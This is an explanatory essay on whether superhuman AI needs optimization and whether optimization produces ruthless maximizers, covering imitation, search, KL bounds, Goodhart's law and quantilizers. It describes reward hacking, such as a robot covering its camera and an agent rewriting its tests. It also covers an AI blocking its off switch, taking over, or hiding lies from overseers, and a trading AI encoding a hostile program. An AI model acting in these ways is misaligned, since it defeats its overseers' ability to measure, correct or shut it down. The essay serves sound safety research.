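# Does superhuman AI performance require optimization, and does that optimization bring back the failures of maximizers?

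## Imitation, optimization and what can go wrong with each

Developers have two broad ways of getting useful behaviour out of a neural network. In imitation learning, they train it to predict what people do and then have it do that. In optimization, they score what it does and train it to raise the score. Most modern systems mix the two. A large language model starts as a base model, a network that learns to predict the next word in a large body of mostly human writing, and later training rewards it for answers that people or programs rate highly. The rule a system uses to choose what to do next, such as which word to write or which move to make in a game, is its policy.

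Many researchers regard imitation as fairly safe and expect it to level off near human ability. They expect optimization to go past human ability, but also to produce systems that maximize a number at the expense of everything it doesn't measure. If they are right about both, nobody can build a system that is superhuman and also safe in the way an imitator is.

### What an imitator takes from people

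An imitation learner learns from examples to predict what an expert would do in a given situation. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) calls this learner the apprentice. Once it predicts well, it can take the action that the expert would most probably have taken. Its skill and its mistakes both come from predicting the expert accurately. A network that predicts weak chess players accurately has to predict their blunders, and an accurate imitator of mathematicians will hardly ever write a proof that no mathematician would think of.

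Imitators learn restraint in the same way. Accountants hardly ever empty their clients' accounts, so an accurate imitator of accountants hardly ever does either, even without a rule against it. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026) that imitators are not ruthless by default, because the humans they copy are not. The essay is otherwise very pessimistic about artificial superintelligence (ASI).

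Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, gave the idea a formal basis. Their imitator deliberately underestimates the probability of each action the demonstrator might take, and with the leftover probability it stops and asks the demonstrator for help. They proved that these requests soon become rare, and that if any event, including a catastrophe, would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in charge the whole time, its probability under the imitator also has an upper bound. Because the guarantee is relative to the demonstrator, the imitator of a careless demonstrator will be careless too. The method also needs someone available to answer the requests.

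Unlike imitation, selection by score alone keeps the highest-scoring candidate whether or not a human would ever have produced it. That candidate may be a brilliant move or a way of cheating the score. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 26 anecdotes of surprising behaviour from across machine learning and concluded that the same optimization process drives both the breakthroughs and the exploits. A policy chosen for its score therefore need not share people's limits or their restraint. It may still share much of both if the candidates came from an imitator and the selection was mild, so the amount of optimization matters as well as its presence.

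### Superhuman by which standard

"Superhuman" always means better than some human standard, and writers on the subject use at least three.

The lowest bar for superhuman performance is to outperform the demonstrators, the people whose behaviour supplied the training data. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) counts a model as transcending its sources if its average reward on a test exceeds that of every individual expert who generated the data. How impressive this is depends on how good the experts are. In *Transcendence* (2024), Zhang, Zhu and colleagues trained a network on chess transcripts, and it sometimes outplays everyone in its dataset, which is a different feat from beating the world champion.

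The best individual is a harder standard, and the usual one for games, where developers test their programs against top professionals. Outside games, the task has to be specified. Abreu and colleagues mention a chatbot that can discuss cryptography, international law and Dostoevsky with equal competence. Probably no living person can match that breadth, but a good cryptographer may still know more cryptography than the chatbot.

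Humanity's accumulated knowledge is the hardest of the three. Silver and Sutton have it in mind in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) when they write that new theorems, technologies and scientific breakthroughs lie beyond what existing human data can capture. So does Byrnes, who points out that people with Stone Age brains invented language, science and industry with no outside source of training data, and asks what it would take for a machine to do something comparable.

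Much of the apparent disagreement comes from switching between these. Zhang's chess network does not refute Silver and Sutton, and an argument that imitation can never produce a new science leaves open whether an imitator can beat the people it learned from.

### Four methods of optimization

The relevant methods all generate candidates and score them. Some then train the policy on the highest-scoring ones, which makes the improvement permanent.

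Best-of-n sampling is the simplest optimization method. The developer draws n outputs from a model, scores each one and keeps the highest-scoring. The network doesn't change, and all the extra computation happens when the model is used. The method can work surprisingly well. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* (2022) reports that for WebGPT, a model that answered questions by browsing the web, taking the best of 64 answers beat the version trained with reinforcement learning.

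Monte Carlo tree search, which Anthony and colleagues used for the board game Hex, looks ahead by simulating games from the current position. At each step of a simulation, the program chooses the move with the highest value of r/n + c√(log N / n), where n is the number of times it has tried the move, r is the total reward from those tries, N is the number of visits to the position, and c is a constant. The first term favours moves that have done well, and the second favours moves the program has seldom tried. When it reaches a new position, it plays out the rest of the game, at random in the simplest version, and credits the result to every move along the path. After 10,000 simulations, it plays the move it has tried most.

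Expert iteration turns the results of search into training data. The network plays against itself to produce positions, a tree search finds a better move in each, and the network learns to imitate the search. The improved network then guides the next round of search towards promising moves. In the Hex experiments, search guided by a trained network won 97% of games against unguided search, while doubling the simulations instead of adding a network won only 56%. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) describes the game-playing program AlphaZero as following the same pattern. The training step is strictly imitation, but the network is imitating an optimizer, so the argument about inherited human restraint no longer applies.

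Verifier-driven reinforcement learning (RL) replaces the search with a checker. *ReSyn* (2026), a paper on generating training problems automatically, describes the loop: the model writes several answers to a question, a verifier scores each one 1 or 0, and an update to the network makes the successful answers more likely and the failures less likely. Nathan Lambert gives two simple examples in *Lecture 5* of a course on training language models. A model asked for the sum of all primes below 20 gets the reward if its final answer is 77, and a model asked for a Fibonacci function gets it if the code returns 55 for the tenth number. Nobody has to supply a worked solution, so the model can in principle find methods that no demonstrator showed it.

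### Measuring the amount of optimization

Researchers often measure how far optimization has moved a policy from the original by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If p(y) is the probability that the original policy produces output y, and q(y) is the probability that the optimized policy does, then the KL divergence of q from p is the average of log(q(y)/p(y)) over outputs drawn from q. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence is 0 nats when the two policies are identical, and it grows as the optimized policy concentrates on outputs that the original rarely produced.

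For best-of-n sampling there is a neat formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

We can rank the base model's outputs from worst to best and give each a position u between 0 and 1, so that a single draw is equally likely to land anywhere in that range. The best of n draws lies below u only if all n draws do, which happens with probability uⁿ. Its density at u is therefore n·uⁿ⁻¹, compared with 1 for the base model. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio over best-of-n draws, which is log n + (n − 1) × (average of log u). The average of log u is −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

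For n = 16, the formula gives 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84 nats. If the base model produces a result once in a million samples, drawing n = 1,000,000 samples gives a 63% chance of getting it at least once, and the formula gives 13.82 − 1.00, or about 12.8 nats. That is more than sixty thousand times as many samples for only seven times the KL divergence, so getting far from the base model by sampling alone takes a very large number of samples.

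The ratio n·uⁿ⁻¹ also never exceeds n, so best-of-16 cannot make any output more than 16 times as likely as it was under the base model. If the base model does something terrible once in a million tries, best-of-16 will select it at most 16 times in a million, however badly designed the score is. At n = 1,000,000, this limit no longer gives any protection. The same arithmetic applies whether the rare output is a new proof or a way of fooling the scorer.

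These figures may be too high. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) showed in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is an upper bound. It is close to the true value when the n draws are unlikely to contain repeats. For a model with only two equally likely outputs, the true value never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula rises without limit as n grows.

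Using KL to compare methods is riskier still. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n for a similar improvement, and they warn against comparing the two this way. A policy can move far in directions unrelated to the score, and a tiny, well-aimed change can greatly alter behaviour. The second possibility matters for safety because developers often penalize KL during training to keep a model near its base. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that this penalty stops being reliable for advanced agents when the base is a predictive model of a trusted policy.

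### Three grades of failure

Designers can rarely measure what they want (the true objective), so they optimize something they can measure (a proxy). Goodhart's law, an adage from economics, describes the usual result: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

The mildest form of this does no damage. Suppose the proxy equals the true value plus independent random noise. Picking the highest proxy score then means picking partly for lucky noise, so on average the winner's true value is lower than its score. Gao and colleagues calculate that when both parts are normally distributed, the real share of the gain is the variance of the true value divided by the total variance, so with equal variances half of the apparent improvement is real. But a higher proxy score still means a higher true value on average. Optimization makes things worse only if the proxy is wrong about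 the kinds of output that optimization pushes towards. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) think this is common, because strong optimization drives a model towards kinds of output that the evaluator's training data barely covered. They also count verifiers as proxies, since a program that checks only the final answer gives a lucky guess with invented reasoning the same reward as a sound derivation.

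A faulty proxy can have more or less serious effects, as a cleaning robot can illustrate. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse and colleagues (2022) imagine a house where a clean attic is worth 1 to the owner, a clean bedroom 1.5 and a clean kitchen 3. Suppose the robot has time to clean either the kitchen or the other two rooms. If it copied the previous housekeeper, it would clean the kitchen, for a true value of 3. If the owner instead rewarded it for the number of clean rooms its camera shows, it would clean the attic and the bedroom. The proxy would rise from 1 to 2, but the true value would fall to 2.5. Researchers call such a decline overoptimization when it comes from pushing too hard on a proxy that was useful at first, and Gao and colleagues measured it in language models. The robot would not be cheating, since it would really have cleaned two rooms. Skalse and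 colleagues show that, in this example, the true value can fall as the proxy rises exactly when the two rank some pair of sets of rooms in opposite orders.

The same robot might find that it can score without cleaning. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) suggests that a robot rewarded for seeing no mess could disable its own vision or cover the mess with something opaque. Reward hacking usually means exploiting loopholes in the evaluator like this, but it takes several forms. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how safety evaluations fail, lists exploiting a learned reward, gaming visible tests, tampering with the test environment and neglecting unmeasured quality, and warns against combining them into one rate.

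A robot can also clean very well and hurt people in the process. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (Amodei et al.) describes a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because that is faster than going around it. A robot that understood its surroundings better might lock the owner out of the kitchen to prevent crumbs, or block its off switch so that it could keep cleaning. Here the camera's report may be accurate and every room spotless, but the robot still does harm because its score leaves things out and it is capable enough to treat people as obstacles.

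These outcomes call for different evidence. A chatbot that pads its answers to raise its reward-model score demonstrates a gap between proxy and truth, and a coding agent that rewrites its tests demonstrates that it will exploit a loophole. Neither behaviour shows that the system would resist being switched off. Wang and colleagues cite experiments in which training on small shortcuts led to broader misbehaviour, so milder failures may well cause more serious ones, but that link has to be demonstrated in each case.

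### Two separate questions

Whether a system needs optimization to exceed human performance is a separate question from whether optimization brings back the failures of maximizers. The answer to either can be yes even if the answer to the other is no.

Chess is a case where optimization produced superhuman play without the worst failures. In the discussion under *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, one commenter brought up Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching through huge numbers of positions. The commenter wrote that it would not have given up a pawn to save humanity, but would not have blackmailed its opponent or bribed a judge either, because its calculations included nothing beyond the board. Byrnes agreed that narrow systems are safe in this sense, but replied that the protection disappears once an AI can run companies or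 invent new sciences. Both sides can accept that superhuman play needs search, but they disagree about what else comes with it as systems become broader.

Optimization can also cause failures without producing superhuman ability. For example, it can lead a housekeeping robot to cover its camera, even if imitation would have been enough for the robot to outperform every housekeeper it learned from.

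## The arguments for and against the need for optimization

Steven Byrnes argues that AI can go far beyond people only through optimization, and that optimization on that scale makes a system ruthless unless someone invents a way to prevent it. His critics dispute nearly every step of this argument, and some hope to exceed human ability with imitation alone.

### Byrnes's argument

Byrnes begins *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* by arguing that an AI that founds a company and runs it for years, or invents a new branch of science, has to take a long series of actions that it would practically never hit on by chance. Byrnes knows of only two explanations for how it finds them that work in practice. Either the AI imitates people who know how to do such things, or it has preferences about the future and searches for actions that satisfy them, which Byrnes calls consequentialism. Reinforcement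 learning and planning algorithms are both consequentialist in this sense.

He then argues that imitation has limits. He accepts that language models, like most experts, can go a small step beyond what others have done. But humanity as a whole has invented one field after another, each building on the last, and he thinks no imitator could do that. He estimates the market for AIs that could do it at a quadrillion dollars, so he expects developers to keep trying until they succeed.

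This leaves two possibilities for language models. If they keep getting most of their ability from imitation, they will never become superintelligent, and some other kind of AI eventually will. If someone finds a way to push them far past the human data, it will be by giving them the full power of consequentialism. In both cases the first superintelligence is a consequentialist, and Byrnes expects it to be ruthless. He thinks a new kind of AI is the more likely route to superintelligence, partly because, as he argues in *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (2026), today's models still owe most of their ability to imitation.

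In a separate Q&A about RL and search, Byrnes explains why he expects ruthlessness. Programmers have to write the reward as code, and the algorithm looks for whatever scores highest, whether or not they intended it. A graduate student once used an evolutionary algorithm to produce a program for five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. The program learned to request moves so far away that its opponent crashed, and it won by default. That was harmless, but a much more capable system rewarded whenever a supervisor pressed an "approve" button could do good work or could kidnap the supervisor's children. A mixture of goals would not help either. An AI that wanted paperclips, staples and other office supplies would be as dangerous as one that wanted only paperclips, because neither would care about people. Byrnes calls RL and search a terrifying way to build general AI, but he doesn't say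 it is certain to be fatal.

### How much of the work search has to do

Some readers doubted that imitation and consequentialism are the only options. Byrnes agreed that conventional programming can also achieve impressive things, but he doesn't think it leads to superintelligence. He says that if another approach plausibly did, many people would be working on it and he would have heard of it. That is a reasonable guess, but it can't rule out an approach that nobody has thought of.

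A bigger problem is that a system can combine imitation and search in any proportion. Suppose a plan has 100 steps, with ten options at each step and only one that works. Choosing at random succeeds once in 10¹⁰⁰ attempts. A system that imitates competent people and gets each step right 90% of the time succeeds about once in 38,000 attempts, so a developer who can recognize a working plan will probably find one among 100,000 samples. The natural logarithm of the total improvement over random choice is about 230. Imitation accounts for nearly 220 of that, and selecting among samples accounts for about 10.5.

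This system needs optimization because a single attempt nearly always fails. But it can choose only among plans that an imitator of people produces at least occasionally, which makes it very different from a planner that starts from nothing. To support his conclusion, Byrnes therefore has to show that superhuman performance will come mostly from search, not just that superhuman systems will use some. He tries to show this by arguing that imitators cannot learn how to learn.

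### What people know and how they learn

In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026), Byrnes describes a man called Joe who spends a month studying category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics. A language model can imitate Joe before the month and Joe after it. Byrnes thinks it can't imitate the change between them well enough to learn a subject that is missing from its training data. A model trained on the diaries of a thousand such students would learn category theory and the usual beginners' mistakes, but it still couldn't invent a new field.

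In a 2025 online debate, Byrnes had put a sharper version to Cole Wyeth, who has proposed building safe AI out of imitations of people. In Byrnes's example, a developer trains AlphaZero to play chess from scratch and stops at an Elo rating of 2500, about grandmaster level. A second network studies the record of AlphaZero's progress, with as many saved versions as the developer likes, and then has to continue that progress up to 3500 without any further training. A player rated 1,000 points below an opponent can expect to score about one point in every 317 games. Byrnes feels very strongly that the second network would fail. AlphaZero improved by playing games, searching for better moves and adjusting its network, tens of millions of times over, and the imitator would have to reproduce the effect of all that without adjusting its own network. He thinks a person goes from confusion to expertise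 over several years by the same kind of process.

Wyeth replied that people learn, so a sufficiently good imitation of a person should learn too. He also pointed out that a network can easily copy a finished version of AlphaZero, because the elaborate training is needed only when starting from nothing. Byrnes agreed about copying a finished player but said that the hard part is getting from 2500 to 3500. After Byrnes clarified that he was also asking about future imitation systems, Wyeth said that the experiment would work if the imitator could use the same simulator and play about as many games as AlphaZero.

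That condition supports much of Byrnes's argument. An imitator that gets better by playing millions of games is presumably learning from its wins and losses, which are not in the record of AlphaZero's earlier progress. Optimization therefore returns as part of the behaviour that the network imitates. Wyeth's position still matters for safety, because a network that imitates how a scientist learns might also pick up the scientist's scruples, whereas one that imitates how AlphaZero learns would be imitating a system that optimizes only for winning.

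The writer Gwern Branwen sketched how a language model could do the searching itself. It would write out a Go position as text, with an estimated value for each of the 361 points, then list the 14 most promising moves and the 14 best replies to each. It would revise its estimates based on what it found and train on the revised version. Byrnes had no particular objection, because his claim is about a network whose weights stay fixed, and a model that keeps changing its own weights in this way is a real learning algorithm.

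Byrnes's claim is about practical machines. He accepts that an ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could copy a learner perfectly, because it could consider every possible program, including the learner itself. One commenter concluded that the limit comes from transformers, the type of network behind language models, rather than from imitation itself. A transformer passes information through a fixed number of layers for each word it produces, so a single pass can perform only about that many successive learning steps. Another commenter thought written reasoning could get around this limit, because a model can write down an insight and build on it later.

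Byrnes doubts that notes would be enough, and proposes a test in which a developer trains a language model on text with all linear algebra removed, gives it linear algebra textbooks to read without changing its weights, and asks it to go beyond them. He predicts that it would fail, because the concepts depend on one another and the model would return to its notes each time without knowing the subject. He says nobody has run the experiment. Success would seriously weaken his argument, but failure wouldn't show whether a different kind of network could do better. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety* (2026) describes continual learning, the ability to keep acquiring knowledge during use, as largely absent from language models so far, so neither side can point to a working example.

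### Beating experts without open-ended discovery

In the comments under *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes describes a test of what he wants a superintelligence to be able to do. Someone seals millions of language models in a box with a virtual world and opens it after the equivalent of thousands of years. The models pass if they have made progress comparable to humanity's since 30,000 BC. This test uses the hardest of the possible standards for "superhuman", humanity's accumulated knowledge, and adds the condition that nobody may help the models.

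An AI might outperform every expert at a set task through speed alone. A faithful copy of a good engineer, running 100 times as fast, would finish a year's work in under four days. Byrnes has made a similar point against Wyeth. He argued that if imitation could capture how a person learns, a developer could run a million copies of that person at 100 times normal speed and get 100 million years of work each calendar year. Wyeth answered that an imitation might not stay faithful over 1,000 years of experience, since no human has lived that long and it isn't clear what the right behaviour would be. Although he defends imitation, he also said that developers will eventually want a plan for going qualitatively beyond human level.

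It also matters that the box is sealed, because real developers keep collecting new data from experts, users and experiments and training new models on it. One commenter under *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* argued that a succession of models can learn in this way even if no single model does. Another thought that AI might automate AI research with very little continual learning, because so many improvements can come from ideas people have already worked out. If so, imitators could transform a field and still fail Byrnes's test.

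Language models have already produced new mathematics, including a result on the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a set on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL*, Byrnes plays down the comparison with human discovery. He says that mathematicians with the right background can quickly understand such results using concepts they already have, whereas AlphaZero overtook centuries of accumulated chess and Go knowledge in 72-hour training runs. This is a fair distinction between solving a problem and building a new discipline. But a proof that no mathematician had found is superhuman by any ordinary standard, so Byrnes's argument provides little evidence about how far such systems can go on well-defined problems. These results also don't show that imitation is enough, because the models were also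 trained with reinforcement learning.

Eliezer Yudkowsky questions whether imitation limits a model to human ability, arguing that predicting people can take more ability than they have. A scientist can read a measurement off an instrument and write it down, but to predict the number, a model has to work out the experiment's result. Similarly, someone can multiply two large primes and write down the product followed by the primes. To predict the primes, a model has to factor the product, which is far harder than multiplying. A network that learned to do this would be superhuman at factoring, even if it had trained only on human text.

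Yudkowsky is right that the training objective keeps rewarding improvement past human level, but that doesn't mean a network will improve that far. A model that can't factor the product can spread its probability over many plausible numbers and get a somewhat worse score. Text of this kind also contains only answers that people already had some way to get, so it doesn't show that a predictor could spend centuries in a sealed box inventing new sciences.

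### Thinking for longer and learning from the result

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has suggested a way to make a model more capable without rewarding it for outcomes in the world. The model first thinks step by step in writing, known as chain of thought, and breaks hard questions into easier ones. This takes longer but should give better answers than it could give immediately. The developer then trains the model to produce the better answers directly, a step called distillation, and can repeat the process with the improved model. Distillation can consist purely of imitating the model's own slower, more careful work.

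Christiano himself doubts that this would be competitive. He guesses that human-level AI with chain of thought alone would fall behind other systems. He thinks distillation by imitation would do much better but would still have a very good chance of losing, because imitation impairs performance and introduces artefacts. He therefore prefers what he calls process-based RL, in which an overseer judges a proposed action and the reward doesn't depend on what happens when the system carries it out. He considers this about as safe as imitation and estimates that it might cut the chance of a fatal competitive disadvantage by 30%. He thinks developers may still have to use outcomes to some extent.

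His doubts are about what developers will need to keep up with rivals, not what superhuman ability requires in principle. He also warns that banning RL would not eliminate optimization. A developer could still search for outputs that a learned model rates highly, or use expert iteration, and end up with reward hacking.

Byrnes's more basic objection to models that learn from their own reasoning is that training on mistaken reasoning makes the model more confident in its mistakes, and the next round builds on them. If each round preserves 99% of what is correct and no errors are fixed, about 37% remains after 100 rounds and almost nothing after 1,000. There has to be some way to select which new ideas to keep, and Byrnes thinks that over centuries this selection must depend on consequences.

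He also doubts that people could discover everything by dividing the work into small pieces. He imagines a long line of competent adults from a century before linear algebra existed, who each work on it for one hour and then pass notes to the next. He expects them to fail however many there are, because it takes much longer than an hour to absorb the concepts well enough to add to them. This problem is serious for schemes that use only short pieces of work, but much less so if each worker has months.

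Wyeth is more hopeful, and weakly favours a bet that small changes, such as periodically training a model on its own reasoning, will be enough for continual learning. Byrnes's argument about errors doesn't rule this out, because people also catch mistakes by rereading, arguing and looking for contradictions, and a model might imitate those habits. In mathematics, a program can check every proof. The program is a selection mechanism, as Byrnes requires, but keeping valid proofs is a very narrow objective. It doesn't reward the model for acquiring money or avoiding shutdown, provided that the model can influence the result only by writing proofs.

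### Whether a pure imitator would be safe

The case for imitation does little for safety if advanced imitators are dangerous. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter argue that they probably wouldn't cause human extinction. They reason that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept everyone's death if they did. A highly advanced imitator should imitate humans well, so it is unlikely to take over the world and let humanity die out.

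Cohen and Hutter defend this against several arguments that a predictor might contain something more dangerous than the people it predicts. One argument, which they attribute to Yudkowsky (2008), is that predicting well requires deciding what to pay attention to, so part of the system may pursue accuracy as a goal and seize resources to achieve it. They reply that this part's actions would only ever have affected a computation that ends when the prediction is output. The simplest account of what those actions do would also cover only that computation, so the part would have no reason to believe that it could affect the outside world.

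In a later argument, which Cohen and Hutter date to 2023, Yudkowsky says that a system that can simulate people making plans must contain a planner, and that the planner may discover that taking control is the best way to reach its goals. Cohen and Hutter answer that predicting people requires human-quality planning, which is often a bit lazy. They add that working out a plan is different from carrying it out. A planner inside the imitator might work out which emails would get a computer factory built, but the factory won't be built unless someone sends them.

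They also consider a hidden planner that imitates people during training only so it can pursue other goals later. This planner would contribute nothing except its approval of the part that does the imitating, so they expect training to replace it with something simpler. They admit that this argument isn't conclusive. Their whole case is theoretical, and it relies on the imitation staying accurate in situations unlike the training data.

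Byrnes mostly agrees with Cohen and Hutter, against Yudkowsky, that imitators are not ruthless by default. Cohen and Hutter claim that imitators are probably safe from one particular disaster, while Byrnes's main argument is that imitators will never become superintelligent. Both claims could be true, and then the open question would be what happens when developers add optimization to an imitator.

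### From optimization to ruthlessness

Several readers told Byrnes that people are an obvious counterexample, since they pursue goals well enough to build a civilization and most of them aren't ruthless. Byrnes agrees, and he even thinks that human brains choose actions by RL and search. He attributes the lack of ruthlessness to social instincts that evolution gave people, in effect an unusual reward function that makes them care about one another, and he says nobody yet knows how to write one for an AI. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he works on what reward function to give a powerful, brain-like AI that is still ruthless.

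Byrnes therefore accepts that a system can use a great deal of optimization without behaving like a ruthless maximizer. He claims that it will behave like one if it is given the kinds of reward that programmers currently know how to write, but new techniques could make that claim false. He thinks a solution probably exists but doesn't treat humans as proof, because kindness might depend on growing up with a human body in a human community.

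One commenter suggested that developers could reproduce evolution's result without understanding how it works. People evolved among others who were good at spotting false friends, and many became real friends. An AI's overseers could check even better, since they can observe all its behaviour, run experiments on it and examine its internal workings. Byrnes replies that a clever person who cared only about having many grandchildren could copy anything a loving parent does that serves that goal, and stop when it no longer did. Rewards for good behaviour would therefore at best favour real and pretended kindness equally. He thinks human kindness survived because evolution had no way to build in such a single-minded goal, and because people aren't good enough at long-term planning to make the most of it. His reply is convincing only if pretending takes little effort and is hard to detect, and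 the commenter denied both.

Other critics put their hopes in character training, which means training a language model to have a stable and decent personality. One commenter thought this character was more than 50% likely to survive later RL and continual learning, but was more nervous about superintelligence. Byrnes expects the character to wear away. In his reply to Branwen's sketch, he imagines a network that learns Pac-Man from players who are kind to the ghosts and is then trained by RL on the score. The network's kindness would soon disappear because it earns no points.

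The commenter's answer was to continue the character training alongside everything else. If character training stops while other learning continues without limit, its share of all training falls towards zero, whereas making it one-tenth of all new training keeps its share at one-tenth. Even then, nine updates towards a higher score might undo whatever the tenth achieves. Byrnes also worries that penalising a system for lying only when someone notices the lie may teach it to avoid getting caught.

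Byrnes has described results that would confuse him, though they might not change his mind. He would definitely be confused if a company trained a model from random weights by verifier-driven RL, without imitation, and the model wasn't ruthless. He would probably be confused if a model remained decent after so much RL that its written reasoning was unrecognizable in any language. And he might be confused if a decent model could do things that its base model would manage only once in 10¹⁰⁰ attempts, however cleverly anyone sampled from it. He doesn't think it would be enough to confuse him if companies used most of their computing power for RL, because imitation could still have a large influence. In the example of the 100-step plan, a one-in-10¹⁰⁰ result would mean that optimization had supplied all 230 nats of the improvement instead of the last 10.5.

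## Mathematical results on bounded and unbounded optimization

Byrnes and his critics disagree partly about how much optimization a superhuman system needs, and how much it can undergo before it loses the restraint it copied from people. Several researchers have proved theorems about how much harm a given amount of optimization can do, and about conditions under which no useful limit exists.

### Picking from the top of a trusted distribution

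In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent that optimizes only up to a point. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of an AI tasked with making money on the stock market, which maximizes its winnings regardless of whether it causes a crash. Taylor's alternative, the quantilizer, starts from a distribution of actions that the designers trust, such as the actions people take in the same situation. It ranks these actions by the proxy, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of them at random, in proportion to how often the trusted distribution produces it. With q = 1, it imitates the trusted distribution. As q approaches zero, it becomes a maximizer over the actions in that distribution.

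Let D(a) be the probability of action a under the trusted distribution and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. Actions below the top fraction have Q(a) = 0. The actions in the top fraction have a total probability of q under D and have to make up the whole of Q, so each becomes 1/q times likelier. (An action that straddles the boundary gets whatever probability is left over, which is less.) So for every action:

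Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

Now let c(a) be any cost that is never negative, including one that nobody has thought of measuring. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives:

expected cost under Q ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under D

A 1% quantilizer of accountants, for instance, does at most 100 times as much damage on average as an ordinary accountant. The bound holds however bad the proxy is, even if nobody knows what the damage consists of.

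Taylor also proved that no other agent with this guarantee can score higher on the proxy. The guarantee requires an agent to stay within 1/q times the trusted cost for every possible cost. If the agent made some action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the trusted distribution, a cost that fell only on that action would break the limit. Each action's probability is therefore capped, and the agent scores highest by taking the best actions as often as their caps allow and never taking the rest, which is what a quantilizer does. In *Another view of quantilizers*, Taylor presents this as an answer to Goodhart's law. A proxy can be accurate on average over ordinary actions and still be wildly wrong about a rare one, because rare actions hardly affect the average, and a maximizer may pick that rare action.

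Adding human-likeness to the score doesn't give the same protection. Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, points out that an agent with a continuous range of actions can suffer unlimited hidden losses if it picks the action with the highest weighted sum of score and human-likeness. It puts all its probability on that action, which may be harmful.

Best-of-n sampling can't make any output more than n times as likely as it is under the base policy, so it obeys the quantilizer's bound with n in place of 1/q. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) implies the same limit. It bounds how far best-of-n can move from the base policy, using a family of measures called Rényi divergences. The most extreme of these is the logarithm of the largest ratio between the two policies' probabilities, which for best-of-n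 is at most log n. A quantilizer picks slightly better outputs under the same cap. With a cap of 100, best-of-100 picks outputs at the 99.0th percentile on average, and a 1% quantilizer picks them at the 99.5th.

Carey works out when the guarantee is worth having. He treats true performance as the proxy score plus a hidden part. If the hidden part can only be harmful, and lowers the demonstrators' performance by k on average, the quantilizer's true performance is at least its average proxy score minus k/q. With k = 0.1 and q = 0.1, hidden harm could lower the quantilizer's performance by as much as 1 point, compared with 0.1 for an imitator. The quantilizer has the better guarantee only if the average proxy score of the top tenth of demonstrations is more than 0.9 above that of all demonstrations.

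The guarantee disappears if the hidden part can also be hugely beneficial. Ordinary actions might then do great good and equally great harm without anyone noticing, and a quantilizer could keep the harm while losing the good that balanced it. In that case, only pure imitation has a guarantee.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simple games with faulty proxies. In one, a simulated robot had to hop forwards, but the proxy rewarded it for leaning forwards, and an ordinary reinforcement learning agent learned to lean until it fell over. The quantilizers, which learned by imitating the top-scoring human runs, outperformed the reinforcement learning agents in all three games. But they clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping game, with q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse in the other two. A network that learns from a few hundred or a few thousand runs only approximates a quantilizer,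 so the theorem didn't strictly apply.

### How quickly the guarantee runs out

A cap of 100 or 1,000 is fairly strict, but superhuman work may need a much looser one. Suppose a task requires 40 moves in a row, each of which a superhuman player finds reliably and a good human player finds half the time. The trusted distribution then contains the whole sequence with probability 2⁻⁴⁰, about one in 1.1 trillion. To play it reliably, a quantilizer needs q to be about 2⁻⁴⁰, so its risk is bounded only by 1.1 trillion times the human risk. If a human would cause a catastrophe once in a billion attempts at the task, the bound is 1,100, which has no force because a probability can't exceed 1. The bound is about 0.05% with 19 such moves and passes 100% with 30.

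The quantilizer might still not cause a catastrophe, because the bound covers the worst case, in which catastrophic sequences are among the very highest-scoring ones. If catastrophes are no more common among the best sequences than among the others, the risk stays at one in a billion however small q is. But that safety comes from a good proxy rather than from the limit on optimization.

A stronger human player makes the bound much tighter. A player who finds each move 90% of the time finds the whole sequence about 1.5% of the time, so the factor falls to 68 and the bound on the risk is about one in 15 million. The strength of the guarantee therefore depends on how often the trusted distribution already produces the superhuman result.

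*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) found a similar dependence in a bound on how far a selection method falls short of the best possible policy. The bound depends on coverage, which is how many times more likely the best policy is than the starting model to produce a given output, averaged over the best policy's outputs. For the 40-move sequence, coverage is 2⁴⁰. The bound includes roughly the square root of coverage, about a million, multiplied by a quantity that includes the proxy's error. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the shortfall can't exceed 1, so a bound of that size is usually uninformative too.

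Capping each move separately doesn't solve the problem. Taylor imagines an AI that buys or sells one share every minute, where the trusted distribution is a coin flip. Another computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, then runs the record as a program after a million trades. The AI could choose its trades to write out the code of a hostile AI. No single trade would be more than twice as likely as under the coin flip, but the whole sequence would be 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ times as likely.

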